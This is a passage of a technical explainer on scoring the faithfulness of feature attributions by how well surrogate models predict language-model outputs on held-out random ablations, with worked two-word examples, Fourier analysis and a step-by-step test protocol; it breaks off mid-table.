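# Faithfulness of feature attributions, measured by predicting model outputs on held-out ablations

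## What feature attributions claim and why ablations are used to check them

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number that represents how far that part pushed the output up or down. If a model classifies a film review as positive, an attribution might give "wonderful" a large positive number, "slow" a negative one and "the" a number close to zero.

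Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one.

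One way to check an attribution is to use it to predict the model's outputs. Researchers remove random parts of the input, predict the new output from the attribution scores, then run the model and compare. Researchers in this area call the attribution faithful if the predictions are close on removals that weren't used to compute it. They usually measure this with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictions account for.

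### What a number for each word means

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. Attribution methods that produce one number per word give positive numbers to both "never" and "fails". These numbers aren't exactly wrong, even though both words usually appear in complaints. A positive number for "never" means that the word raised the sentiment score, so the score should drop without it. When Kang and colleagues hid "never" from the model, leaving "fails to impress", the score did drop, from positive to negative.

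Adding attributions together can give the wrong prediction. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" alone lowers the score by 5 and hiding "fails" alone lowers it by 4. If each word had its own separate effect, hiding both would lower the score by 9. But hiding both leaves "Her acting to impress", which is clumsy but not a complaint, so a model that handles double negatives should rate it well above the version with only "never" hidden. Choosing different numbers can't solve this, because any two that match the single removals also add up to the same wrong prediction for the double removal. Someone who took the positive number for "fails" at face value would also expect the word to raise the score of a review without "never", where it lowers it.

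An interaction is the effect the two words have together beyond their separate effects. Some interactions flip a meaning, but others, probably more common, only weaken each word's effect. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives an example from a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, further trained to classify sentiment. The model rated "a bad movie" negative with confidence 0.9981, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" negative with confidence 0.9984. Each adjective counts for less alongside the others than it would alone, so adding up their separate effects would greatly overestimate their combined effect.

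You can't tell from English grammar which interactions a model has. An expert using *M2Lens* (2021), a tool for inspecting sentiment models, found a model that treated "not" and "bad" in a double negation as two separate signs of a negative opinion. One number per word may describe that model fairly, and an explanation that presented "not bad" as an interaction would be false, even if it looked sensible.

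### The basic terms

A *feature* is a removable unit of the input, such as a word, a sentence, a document or a patch of an image. An input has n features. An *ablation* removes or replaces some of them and runs the model again, and a *mask* lists which features were kept (1) and which were ablated (0). If each word is a feature, "Her acting never fails to impress" has n = 6, and the mask that hides only "never" is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Six features allow 2⁶ = 64 masks, few enough to run the model on all of them. A hundred features allow more than 10³⁰, so for inputs of ordinary length any method has to work from a small sample of masks.

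The *value function* f is the single number that one reads from the model for a given mask. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability. A model that writes text has no such ready-made number, so they take the answer the model gave to the full input and measure how probable that answer is when the model sees only the masked input. They measure this as the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. As a result, f falls whenever the model moves away from its original answer, even if the new answer is equally good.

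Attributions based on Shapley values average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. Sarpong and Commey think the most consequential choice in these methods is often the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are absent. "Absent" has no single meaning. An analyst can replace the missing features with fixed values, or average over the values they would typically take given the remaining features. These two procedures agree only when the features are statistically independent, so they can give different results for text, where the words in a sentence depend on each other.

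A *surrogate* is a simple function, built from the attributions, that predicts f for any mask. The simplest kind adds the numbers for the remaining features to a constant. A *marginal attribution* has one number per feature and none for combinations, so it can only be used to build this kind of surrogate. LIME and SHAP, probably the two best-known methods, both produce marginal attributions. Other methods also include terms for interactions, such as a number added only when "never" and "fails" are both present. The *order* of an interaction is the number of features in it, two in this case.

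Kang and colleagues apply the same scheme to reviews, to questions that a model answers from retrieved documents, and to questions about images. The terms carry over like this:

| Term | Film review | Question with retrieved documents | Question about an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a word | a document | a patch |
| Mask | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1): all words but "never" | (1, 0, 1): all but the second of three documents | (0, 1, 1, 1): all but the first of four patches |
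| Ablation | classify the review with "never" hidden | ask again without the second document | ask again with the first patch hidden |
| Value function | logit of the positive class | log-probability of the original answer | log-probability of the original answer |
| Marginal attribution | one number for "fails" | one number for the second document | one number for the first patch |
| Interaction | "never" together with "fails" | two documents that each hold half of the answer | two patches that show the scene only together |
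| Surrogate | constant, plus the numbers of the words kept, plus a term for the pair | the same sum over documents | the same sum over patches |

### Why looking at the explanation is not enough

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They argue that asking people whether an attribution makes sense measures its plausibility, when a check should measure its faithfulness. People can't judge faithfulness without already knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an attribution with words that human annotators marked as important has the same problem, because the annotators recorded their own reasons rather than how the model reached its output.

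*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the gap between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. Asking people which words would sway them, then presenting their answer as the explanation of the model, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

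An explanation can help people work with a model without being faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which highlights to trust, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words and marks are chosen at random. Judging attributions by their plausibility can also lead people to reject a faithful one, because a model may rely on irrelevant words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Their attribution for one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A plausibility check would have marked this attribution down because those words have no bearing on religion, but the attribution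 had exposed a real fault in the classifier. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

An attribution implies predictions about how the model will behave. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat-maps, which colour a text according to its attributions, as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. Such claims can be stress-tested. If the highlighted words matter, erasing them should change the output. Lyu and colleagues discuss a version of this test that uses the attribution's sign. If a feature has a positive weight for a label, removing it should lower the model's confidence in that label. They accept this as a sanity check, but note that removing words may lower confidence merely because the remaining text is strange.

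Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a test of this general kind on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram, but removed the moral difficulty so that one answer was plainly correct. The model chose that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failures mostly to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", yet replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Their own method, SPEX, identified a combination of four words, made up of two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms eliminated nearly all the failures.

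This is a single prompt, chosen by the people who developed the winning method. Replacing a word with a synonym is also a different ablation from hiding it, so an attribution computed from one may not hold for the other. Still, the example shows that an attribution can look reasonable but poorly predict what will change the output.

Removing features one at a time would not have caught the problem in the review sentence. "Never" has a positive attribution and the score drops without it, so it passes the sign check. "Fails" would presumably pass too. Only removing both words at once exposes the error in the marginal attribution, and nobody can list in advance all the combinations worth trying. Random masks are used for this reason, because they remove many features together in arbitrary combinations. For each mask, the surrogate has to predict the value of f, whereas the sign check tests only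 the direction of the change.

### Three uses of the word "faithfulness"

Jacovi and Goldberg broadly describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, as they pointed out in 2020 and Lyu and colleagues repeated in 2024. In practice, each group of researchers defines it by whatever test it runs.

The R² on held-out masks is one such test, but a much narrower one. Lyu and colleagues would class it as predictive power evaluation, which uses the explanation to predict the model's decisions on unseen examples. They think the most rigorous form derives the prediction directly from the explanation, as a surrogate does, so that no human or second model can affect the result. They worry that good test examples for this form are hard to produce in quantity. Random masks avoid this shortage because a computer can generate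 any number of them, but many of the resulting inputs are ones that no person would write.

The narrow score also meets Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness. They thought it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that methods are "not faithful", because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. R² is a graded score, and it can be computed separately for each input.

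Predicting outputs on held-out ablations can't by itself show that a surrogate is faithful in the broad sense of capturing the model's reasoning. That conclusion also needs what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list it as something researchers rely on, without endorsing it. Lyu and colleagues reject it because different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by quite different procedures, a counterexample that seems decisive. A surrogate with a very high R² describes how the output depends on which features are present, but it may not resemble the computation inside the network at all.

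The word "faithfulness" has a separate use for the explanations that language models write about themselves. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words they needed to classify a text, blanked out those words, and gave the redacted text to the same model in a fresh session. If the model could still classify it, the list was unfaithful. Results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the word lists were faithful on only two of the four datasets. The models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. As Kang and colleagues remark, a self-explanation is more text from the model, with whatever faults the model's text has. The feature attributions they study come from an outside procedure that compares inputs with outputs, so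 a good score for one kind of explanation is no evidence about the other.

### Where the prediction test comes from

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, already had most of the elements of this approach. It describes an input by which of its words or image regions are present, runs the model on versions with random parts removed, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the same samples could be used to estimate the explanation's faithfulness, and that the estimate could be shown to the user. But the linear model was fitted to those samples, so the estimate tends to be too high. In their main experiment on faithfulness, they instead trained classifiers simple enough that the features in use were known, at most ten per input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. That test can't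 be run on a large neural network, because nobody knows in advance which features it uses.

Testing on held-out ablations was explicit by 2022, when Ilyas, Park and colleagues studied how a model's output depends on its training examples in *Datamodels*. An ablation in this work means training a new model on a random subset of the data. They fitted linear surrogates to the resulting outputs, tested them on newly drawn subsets, and reported a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual outputs.

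Kang and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the inputs of language models. They fit a surrogate for each input, drew 10,000 random test masks, and reported the average R² as "faithfulness", a definition they credited to earlier work from 2023. On one dataset they also measured how well the interactions they found matched the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. They reported this measure of plausibility under a different name, separate from the faithfulness score. Their tests used DistilBERT and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Most published measurements come from models of roughly this size, up to about 8 billion parameters, and how well they carry over to the far larger systems now in use is an open question.

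## The faithfulness score and a worked example

The faithfulness score compares a surrogate's errors with the errors of a much cruder guess. Write m for a mask, f(m) for the model's output under that mask, g(m) for the surrogate's prediction, and f̄ for the average of f over all masks. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (f(m) − g(m))² / Σ (f(m) − f̄)²

where both sums run over all 2ⁿ masks. The sum on top is the surrogate's total squared error. The sum underneath is the total squared error of someone who ignores the mask and answers f̄ every time. Kang and colleagues use this formula, and so do Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, where they introduce a successor to SPEX that needs about a tenth as many model runs.

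A score of 1 means every prediction is exact. At 0.8, the surrogate's squared error is a fifth of the constant guess's, and at 0 the surrogate does no better than the constant guess. A negative score means it does worse. The score has no lower limit, because the bottom sum depends only on the model, while a bad surrogate can make the top sum arbitrarily large. Kang and colleagues found that SHAP averaged −17.31 on film reviews of more than a thousand words, so its squared error was on average about 18 times that of the constant guess. The Shapley-Taylor index, a relative of SHAP with terms for interactions, averaged −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words when it included sets of up to three words. That group had only 20 reviews, so a single score near −14,200 could produce this average even if the other 19 were nearly perfect. You can therefore learn little about the typical input from a very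 negative average.

For long inputs, researchers estimate the score from a random sample of masks. Dividing both sums by 2ⁿ turns them into averages, which a random sample estimates well. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of masks. Butler and colleagues use 1,000 random test masks per input, which gives an average a standard error of about 3% of the standard deviation of the values being averaged. With 10,000 masks, it is 1%. The estimate can still be wrong if a few rare masks account for most of the surrogate's error, since the sample may contain none of them.

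### Two words and four masks

Suppose an input has just two features, the words "never" and "fails". In this invented example, f is 2 when both words are kept, −1 when only one is kept, and 0 when neither is. The mean of f is 0, so the total squared deviation is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6.

An additive surrogate has the form c + a·m₁ + b·m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the mask's entries for "never" and "fails". The best value of a is the average effect of adding "never" with "fails" present and with it absent. Adding "never" raises f from −1 to 2 when "fails" is present, a change of +3, and lowers f from 0 to −1 when "fails" is absent, a change of −1. The average is 1, which is the Banzhaf value of "never". By symmetry b is also 1, and c = −1 makes the average prediction equal the average of f.

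| Words kept | Mask | f | Prediction of −1 + m₁ + m₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "never" only | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "fails" only | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 4, so R² = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. No other choice of a, b and c gives a higher R².

Plenty of choices do worse, including some that look sensible. Someone who tested only single removals would see that f drops by 3 when either word goes, and would give each word a 3. The surrogate −4 + 3m₁ + 3m₂ is exactly right for the full input and for both single removals. It also predicts −4 for the empty input, where f is 0, and this one error of 4 contributes 16 to the top sum. The score is 1 − 16/6, or about −1.67. (The surrogate that one builds from Shapley values scores −1/3 here.)

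Adding a term for the pair removes the error. The function −m₁ − m₂ + 4m₁m₂ gives 2, −1, −1 and 0 on the four masks, so R² = 1. A perfect fit is guaranteed here, since four adjustable numbers can match any four outputs. For n features, the corresponding surrogate would need 2ⁿ terms, so it is more interesting to ask how high a surrogate with only a few of them can score.

The number for "never" has also changed sign, from +1 to −1. Both numbers are correct, because the word raises the score by 1 on average over all masks but lowers it by 1 when "fails" is absent. The number a surrogate gives a word therefore depends on which other terms the surrogate contains, so comparing these numbers between methods can be misleading.

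### Where the definition comes from

Both SPEX and ProxySPEX credit the definition to Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, published at NeurIPS 2023. They argued that an attribution can match the model on the original input but stop matching it once part of the input is removed. In one of their examples, SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0%, but removing it lowered the network's output by only 6.6%.

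They prove that an explanation can't at once be simple enough to read, agree exactly with the model on the input in question ("efficiency"), and stay the same function whichever features are present ("consistency"). If one simple function matched the model exactly on every mask, then the model, viewed as a function of masks, would itself be that simple function and would need no explanation. For example, the surrogate −1 + m₁ + m₂ is simple and applies unchanged to all four masks, but it outputs 1 on the full input, where the model outputs 2.

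Since some error is unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring it. Their measure, the *interpretation error*, is the average of |f(m) − g(m)|ᵖ over masks, raised to the power 1/p. With p = 2 and every mask counting equally, this is the root-mean-square error of the surrogate. It isn't R² itself, but the conversion is short:

R² = 1 − (interpretation error)² / (variance of f)

Dividing by the variance matters because the raw error depends partly on how much the ablations change the output. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on an image classifier by removing up to 16 regions of each picture. LIME's interpretation error over all masks was 0.252 when they replaced the missing regions with the average pixel value, and 0.039 when they used a blurred copy of the picture. The errors of every other method they tried also fell by a factor of nearly five or more, so the drop probably came from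 blurring changing the output less, rather than from LIME explaining the classifier six times better. R² corrects for this by comparing the error with how much f varies. It also puts errors for a logit and a log-probability on the same scale. However, R² is unstable when f hardly varies and undefined when f is constant.

### The Fourier form

The best additive surrogate scored 1/3 in the example, and that figure can be read directly from f if one writes f in a different way. For any set T of features, define a *parity function* that equals +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and −1 when it keeps an odd number. Every value function is a weighted sum of these parity functions:

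f(m) = Σ F(T) · (parity of T under m)

The sum runs over all sets T, including the empty one, whose parity is always +1. The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T, which is the average over all masks of f times the parity of T.

| Words kept | f | Parity of {never} | Parity of {fails} | Parity of {never, fails} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| "never" only | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
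| "fails" only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| neither | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The average for "never" is (−2 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5, and the average for "fails" is (−2 − 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5. For the pair, it is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1. The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, which is 0 here.

A negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping the word raises f, because the parity is −1 when the word is present. Kang and colleagues show that a feature's Banzhaf value is exactly −2 times its Fourier coefficient, so the value for "never" is −2 × −0.5 = 1, as before. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite convention, coding a kept feature as +1 and a removed one as −1, which reverses the sign of the coefficient for every set with an odd number of features.

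The Fourier form is less readable than −m₁ − m₂ + 4m₁m₂, but dropping its pair term leaves the best additive surrogate, with no refitting. The remaining terms are −0.5 times each single parity. Since the parity of one word is 1 − 2m, they sum to −1 + m₁ + m₂. Dropping the pair term from the readable form leaves −m₁ − m₂, which predicts −2 for the full input and scores −1.67.

### R² as a share of the variance

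The Fourier form behaves this well because the parity functions don't overlap. If you multiply the parities of two different sets and average over all masks, you get 0. The parity of a set multiplied by itself is always 1. So when one squares the Fourier form of f and averages, all the cross terms vanish, and what remains is *Parseval's identity*:

average of f² over all masks = Σ F(T)²

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean, so the variance of f is the sum of the squares of all the other coefficients. In the example, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, which matches the total squared deviation of 6 divided by the four masks. The two single words together account for 0.5 of the 1.5, and the pair accounts for the remaining 1.

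Zhang and colleagues apply the identity to the difference between f and a surrogate. If G(T) is the surrogate's own coefficient for T, the mean squared error is the sum of (F(T) − G(T))² over all sets. Where the surrogate has no term for T, G(T) is 0 and the whole of F(T)² counts as error. Rearranging gives

R² = (share of f's variance in the terms the surrogate has) − (squared errors in the coefficients of those terms) / (variance of f)

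For −1 + m₁ + m₂ the coefficients are exactly right, so R² is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The surrogate −4 + 3m₁ + 3m₂ has the same terms, but its coefficients are −1 for the constant and −1.5 for each word. Each of the three is off by 1, so R² = 1/3 − 3/1.5 = −1.67.

A low score can therefore mean that the surrogate lacks terms it needs, or that it has the right terms with bad coefficients. Zhang and colleagues call the sum of the squared coefficient errors the *truthful gap*, and they report estimates of it for several methods. Those estimates are hard to trust because the formula they print for estimating the gap squares the sum of the errors instead of summing their squares, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

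Adding interactions can make a surrogate worse because each coefficient is estimated with some error. Suppose an input has 100 features, f has mean 0, and we estimate every coefficient by plain averaging over 10,000 random masks. The random error in each estimate lowers R² by about 0.0001, so the 100 single features together lower it by 0.01. Adding all 4,950 pairs raises the total loss to about 0.5, so the pairs would have to hold roughly half of the variance before including them improved R². Better estimation methods reduce this loss, mostly by keeping a small number of terms and setting the rest to zero.

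The identity also shows that high faithfulness implies accurate Fourier coefficients, as Butler and colleagues point out. At R² = 0.9, the squared errors in all the coefficients add up to a tenth of the variance, so the surrogate can't have missed any large coefficient. It may still have missed an interaction that accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, or given it the wrong sign.

### The cap on marginal attributions

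The surrogate built from a marginal attribution has Fourier coefficients only for the empty set and the single features. Even with perfect coefficients, its score can't exceed the share of f's variance that comes from single features. The rest comes from interactions, which no marginal attribution can capture under uniform masks, whatever the method or the mask budget. Kang and colleagues prove the same for higher orders. The best surrogate with terms up to a given order has the same coefficients as f up to that order and omits all higher-order terms.

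The cap depends on the kind of interaction. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it sees all of k particular sentences, with f = 1 if they are all present and 0 otherwise. The sentences' individual effects then account for k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, which is 2/3 for two sentences, 3/7 (about 0.43) for three and 4/15 (about 0.27) for four. The cap is the same if any one of the k sentences is enough. Interactions that reverse an effect lower the cap further. Suppose f is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one is present. Each word's average effect is then zero, so no marginal attribution can beat the constant guess.

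For short inputs, one can read the cap from published scores. Kang and colleagues fitted Banzhaf values and also Faith-Banzhaf indices, which give the best surrogate up to a chosen order when all masks count equally. They used at least 16,128 masks per input, while an input with 11 features has only 2,048, so coefficient errors should be small for the shortest inputs. The average scores for inputs of 8 to 15 features were:

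| Highest order of term | Film reviews (words), DistilBERT | HotpotQA questions (sentences), Llama with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

In the reviews, single words account for 84% of the variance and pairs for another 12 points, so a marginal attribution is a fair summary of that model on those texts, despite double negatives. In HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining facts from several sentences, single sentences account for only 38%. This is close to the 3/7 (about 43%) for an answer that needs three sentences, but the match may be a coincidence, since a log-probability doesn't switch between two values. Even terms up to order four leave 16% of the variance unexplained.

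Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a quite different model, a small convolutional network that classified film reviews, with sentences as the features. LIME's interpretation error over all masks was 0.089. Their own method's error was 0.052 with terms up to pairs and 0.048 with terms up to triples. The squared error with pairs is about a third of LIME's, and adding triples reduces it only slightly more. Not all of the improvement comes from interactions, because LIME gives more weight to masks near the original input, so its coefficients aren't the best ones for uniform masks.

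The cap also shows up when researchers use more masks. Butler and colleagues fitted an additive surrogate with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, on tasks with roughly 60 to 500 features. The surrogate's score levelled off as they added masks, while the score of ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, kept rising. They interpret the plateau as the limit of marginal attribution, and Parseval's identity supports that interpretation. More masks reduce the error in the surrogate's coefficients, but not the error from the terms it lacks.

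All of this assumes that every mask counts equally. With a different set or weighting of masks, the parity functions are not orthogonal, and the cap on additive predictors changes. For example, the additive predictor −4 + 3m₁ + 3m₂ makes no errors on the three masks that remove at most one of the two words, so it scores 1 on those masks, but it scores −1.67 on all four.

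## How to run the test

The test has eight steps, and a choice at any of them can change the score. The table lists the steps in order, with the settings that three groups of researchers used. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues ran the whole test. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, ran only the first six steps. They traced which earlier parts of a conversation an AI agent's statement depended on. One method they tried, ContextCite, fits an additive surrogate to random ablations. They didn't need R² because they evaluated the method by comparing its results with annotated sources.

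| Step | Kang and colleagues | Butler and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit of removal | words or sentences | words, sentences, or image patches together with caption words | sentences |
| 2. Manner of removal | a placeholder token | a placeholder token, or a zeroed image patch | attention mask set to zero |
| 3. Output number | class logit, or log-probability of the original answer | the same, or a matching score for images and captions | log-odds of the target text |
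| 4. Chance of keeping a feature | 1/2 for test masks, a coded pattern for fitting | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5. Mask budget | 16,128 to 43,008 | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n | 64 |
| 6. Fitting | decoding algorithm, with cross-validation for rival methods | five-fold cross-validation | fixed penalty of 0.01 |
| 7. Test masks per input | 10,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 8. Inputs | 160 reviews, 100 questions from each of two datasets | 20 reviews, 50 inputs from each of three other datasets | none scored by R² |

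### Choosing the unit of removal

The units to ablate should match what the attribution is meant to explain. Someone who wants to know which retrieved document misled a model should remove whole documents, while someone debugging a sentiment classifier will probably want to remove individual words. Smaller units give more detail, but there are more of them, so the test needs more model runs.

The unit also determines which interactions exist. If "never fails" counts as one feature, every ablation removes both words or neither, so the interaction between them becomes part of a single feature's effect, which a marginal attribution can capture. An R² for sentences therefore isn't comparable with an R² for words, even on the same text and model. Sarpong and Commey give a similar warning about attributions in general.

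The choice of unit can favour one method over another. Tang and colleagues compared sentences with single words on ten conversations from each of two benchmarks. A method that averages the model's attention weights mostly worked better with sentences, while AttnTrace, which applies attention to random subsets of the text, worked better with words. They measured agreement with annotated sources, so R² might show a different pattern, but a comparison on only one kind of unit could miss this sort of reversal.

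Some of the input usually has to stay in every run. For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues treat only the sentences of the articles as features and never remove the question. If they had removed it in half of the runs, much of the variation in f would have come from whether the model had a question to answer.

### Choosing how to remove it

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. Deletion adds no strange symbols, but it shifts the position of everything that follows, and the words on either side can join into a new sentence. Deleting "never" from the running example gives "Her acting fails to impress", which is fluent and has the opposite meaning.

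A placeholder leaves a visible gap instead. It can be one of the model's special tokens, such as the one for an unknown word or the one for a hidden word. The choice may matter for DistilBERT, which was originally trained with the hidden-word token blanking out parts of sentences. Kang and colleagues describe masking with the hidden-word token in their main text and with the unknown-word token in their appendix. Longer features, such as sentences, can be replaced with a single placeholder or with one per token, and a single placeholder shortens the input.

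Tang and colleagues leave the text in place and change the attention mask, a list that marks which tokens the model may draw on. Setting a sentence's entries to zero cuts it off from the rest of the computation. They prefer this to deletion because the target text keeps the same token positions in every run. Masking requires direct access to the model, so someone who can only send text to a company's servers has to use deletion or a placeholder.

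For images, the usual replacements are a blurred patch, an average colour or zeros. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into a grid of 48 cells and blurred the cells they wanted to remove. Sarpong and Commey advise against zeros and recommend a blurred or average image. A zero can mean black in the raw image but an average colour after normalisation.

The same test can measure attributions to parts of the model. Butler and colleagues removed attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by setting their outputs to zero. They then divided the layer's combined head output by the fraction of its heads they had kept. Without this scaling, removing half of the heads would also have shrunk the combined output, regardless of which heads were removed.

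None of these replacements is neutral, and all of them can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution should depend on the replacement, because changing the replacement changes the question being answered, and that the mistake is to leave the choice unstated. The fitting masks and the test masks should therefore use the same replacement. If an analyst fits an attribution on blurred patches and tests it on black ones, a low score may only mean that the two replacements affect the model differently.

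### Choosing the output number

For a classifier, a good reason to prefer measuring the logit over the probability is that converting logits to probabilities can create apparent interactions. Suppose that a model's logit is 0 without two words and that each word adds 3. The logits are then 0, 3, 3 and 6, and an additive surrogate predicts them perfectly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 and nearly 1.00, so the second word adds almost nothing after the first. The best additive surrogate for the probabilities has an R² of only about 0.75, and the remaining quarter of the variance is an interaction that comes entirely from the conversion.

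When a model must choose between two answers, the difference between their log-probabilities is a natural output to predict. For the trolley problem, Kang and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". The difference is unaffected by changes that shift both log-probabilities equally. The log-probability of "True" alone would also fall if a masked prompt led the model to write something else, such as a request for clarification.

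For longer answers, researchers mostly use the log-probability of the original answer. This takes one pass and no random sampling, because the model only scores existing text. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change R² within one input, because the answer has the same length in every run, so f and the predictions are scaled by the same constant. Taking the logarithm does change R², for the same reason as with logits. Butler and colleagues say in their main text that they used perplexity, but in their appendix that they used log-perplexity for one of the same datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so the two could give different scores.

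The tester can instead have the model write a new answer for each mask and measure how similar it is to the original. Paraphrases of the original answer can then count as similar, but this takes more compute and the similarity measure has its own errors. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Butler and colleagues use the contrastive loss, which measures how well an image and its caption match compared with other pairs.

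The choice of model also affects what a high R² shows. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the conversations that Tang and colleagues studied, but they computed the attributions with open models of up to 8 billion parameters that read the transcripts. A high R² in such a setting would support the attribution as an account of the open model, but it wouldn't show what GPT-4.1 had relied on.

### Drawing the masks

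Keeping each feature independently with probability 1/2 makes all 2ⁿ masks equally likely, as the definition of the score requires. For long inputs, nearly all of these masks remove about half of the features. With 100 features, 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60, and a mask that keeps 90 or more practically never occurs. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the attributions predict the effects of small edits to a long input.

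Only the test masks have to be uniform for the scores to be comparable, so the masks for fitting can come from a different distribution. SHAP's usual sampling scheme favours masks that keep very few or nearly all features. SPEX uses masks based on error-correcting codes, which make it possible to identify the large interactions.

The number of masks varies widely between papers. For an input of 40 sentences, Kang and colleagues would use 27,648 masks at their main setting, while the formula of Butler and colleagues gives between 426 and 1,703. The n log₂ n in that formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero terms from few measurements. In that theory, the number of measurements needed grows as the number of non-zero terms times the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. If the number of non-zero terms grows in proportion to the number of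 features n, and the candidates are all sets of up to d features (roughly nᵈ of them), the product grows as n log n. Butler and colleagues call this a heuristic because the theorems don't directly apply to language models.

Tang and colleagues fitted ContextCite on 64 masks, although the conversations in one of their benchmarks had a median of 77 sentences. That gives 64 equations for 77 unknown weights and a constant. Without a penalty, infinitely many surrogates would normally fit the training results exactly, so the training fit would carry no information. The penalty selects a surrogate with few non-zero weights, and fresh masks can test whether that surrogate is the right one.

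With so few fitting runs, testing can take far longer than fitting. Sixty-four runs took 9.5 seconds per target on the shorter conversations and 25.5 seconds on the longer ones. At the same speed, 1,000 test masks would take about two and a half minutes per target on the shorter conversations and nearly seven on the longer ones, and 10,000 would take ten times as long. But you can use the same test runs for every method in a comparison, because f doesn't depend on the attribution.

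### Fitting without using the test masks

Most surrogates have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. The analyst can choose them by five-fold cross-validation, using only the training masks. The masks are divided into five parts. For each candidate setting, the analyst fits the surrogate on four parts, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The analyst then picks the setting with the lowest average error and refits on all the training masks.

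Butler and colleagues use this procedure to choose among 18 configurations of ProxySPEX's decision trees (three depths, three numbers of trees and two learning rates). ProxySPEX can also re-estimate the selected coefficients by regression as a last step, and they include this step only when it lowers the cross-validation error. If they had made these choices on the test masks, the reported score would have been the best of several tries and therefore somewhat too high.

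Settings that apply to all inputs need a second kind of hold-out. Tang and colleagues set aside 30 of the 109 conversations in one benchmark to choose such settings. They set aside whole conversations because each contains several statements to explain, and statements from the same conversation share most of their context.

### Short inputs leave few masks to hold out

In their 2026 account of SPEX, Butler and colleagues describe faithfulness as accuracy on *unseen* test ablations. Random test masks are almost certain to be unseen when the input has a hundred features, but on short inputs most of them will have been seen already. For example, eight features have only 256 possible masks, and Kang and colleagues' nominal budget at that length is 16,128 masks.

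If B training masks are drawn at random, the expected share of test masks that already occurred in training is about 1 − e^(−B/2ⁿ). For the budgets in *SPEX*, this gives:

| Features | Possible masks | Training samples | Test masks already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
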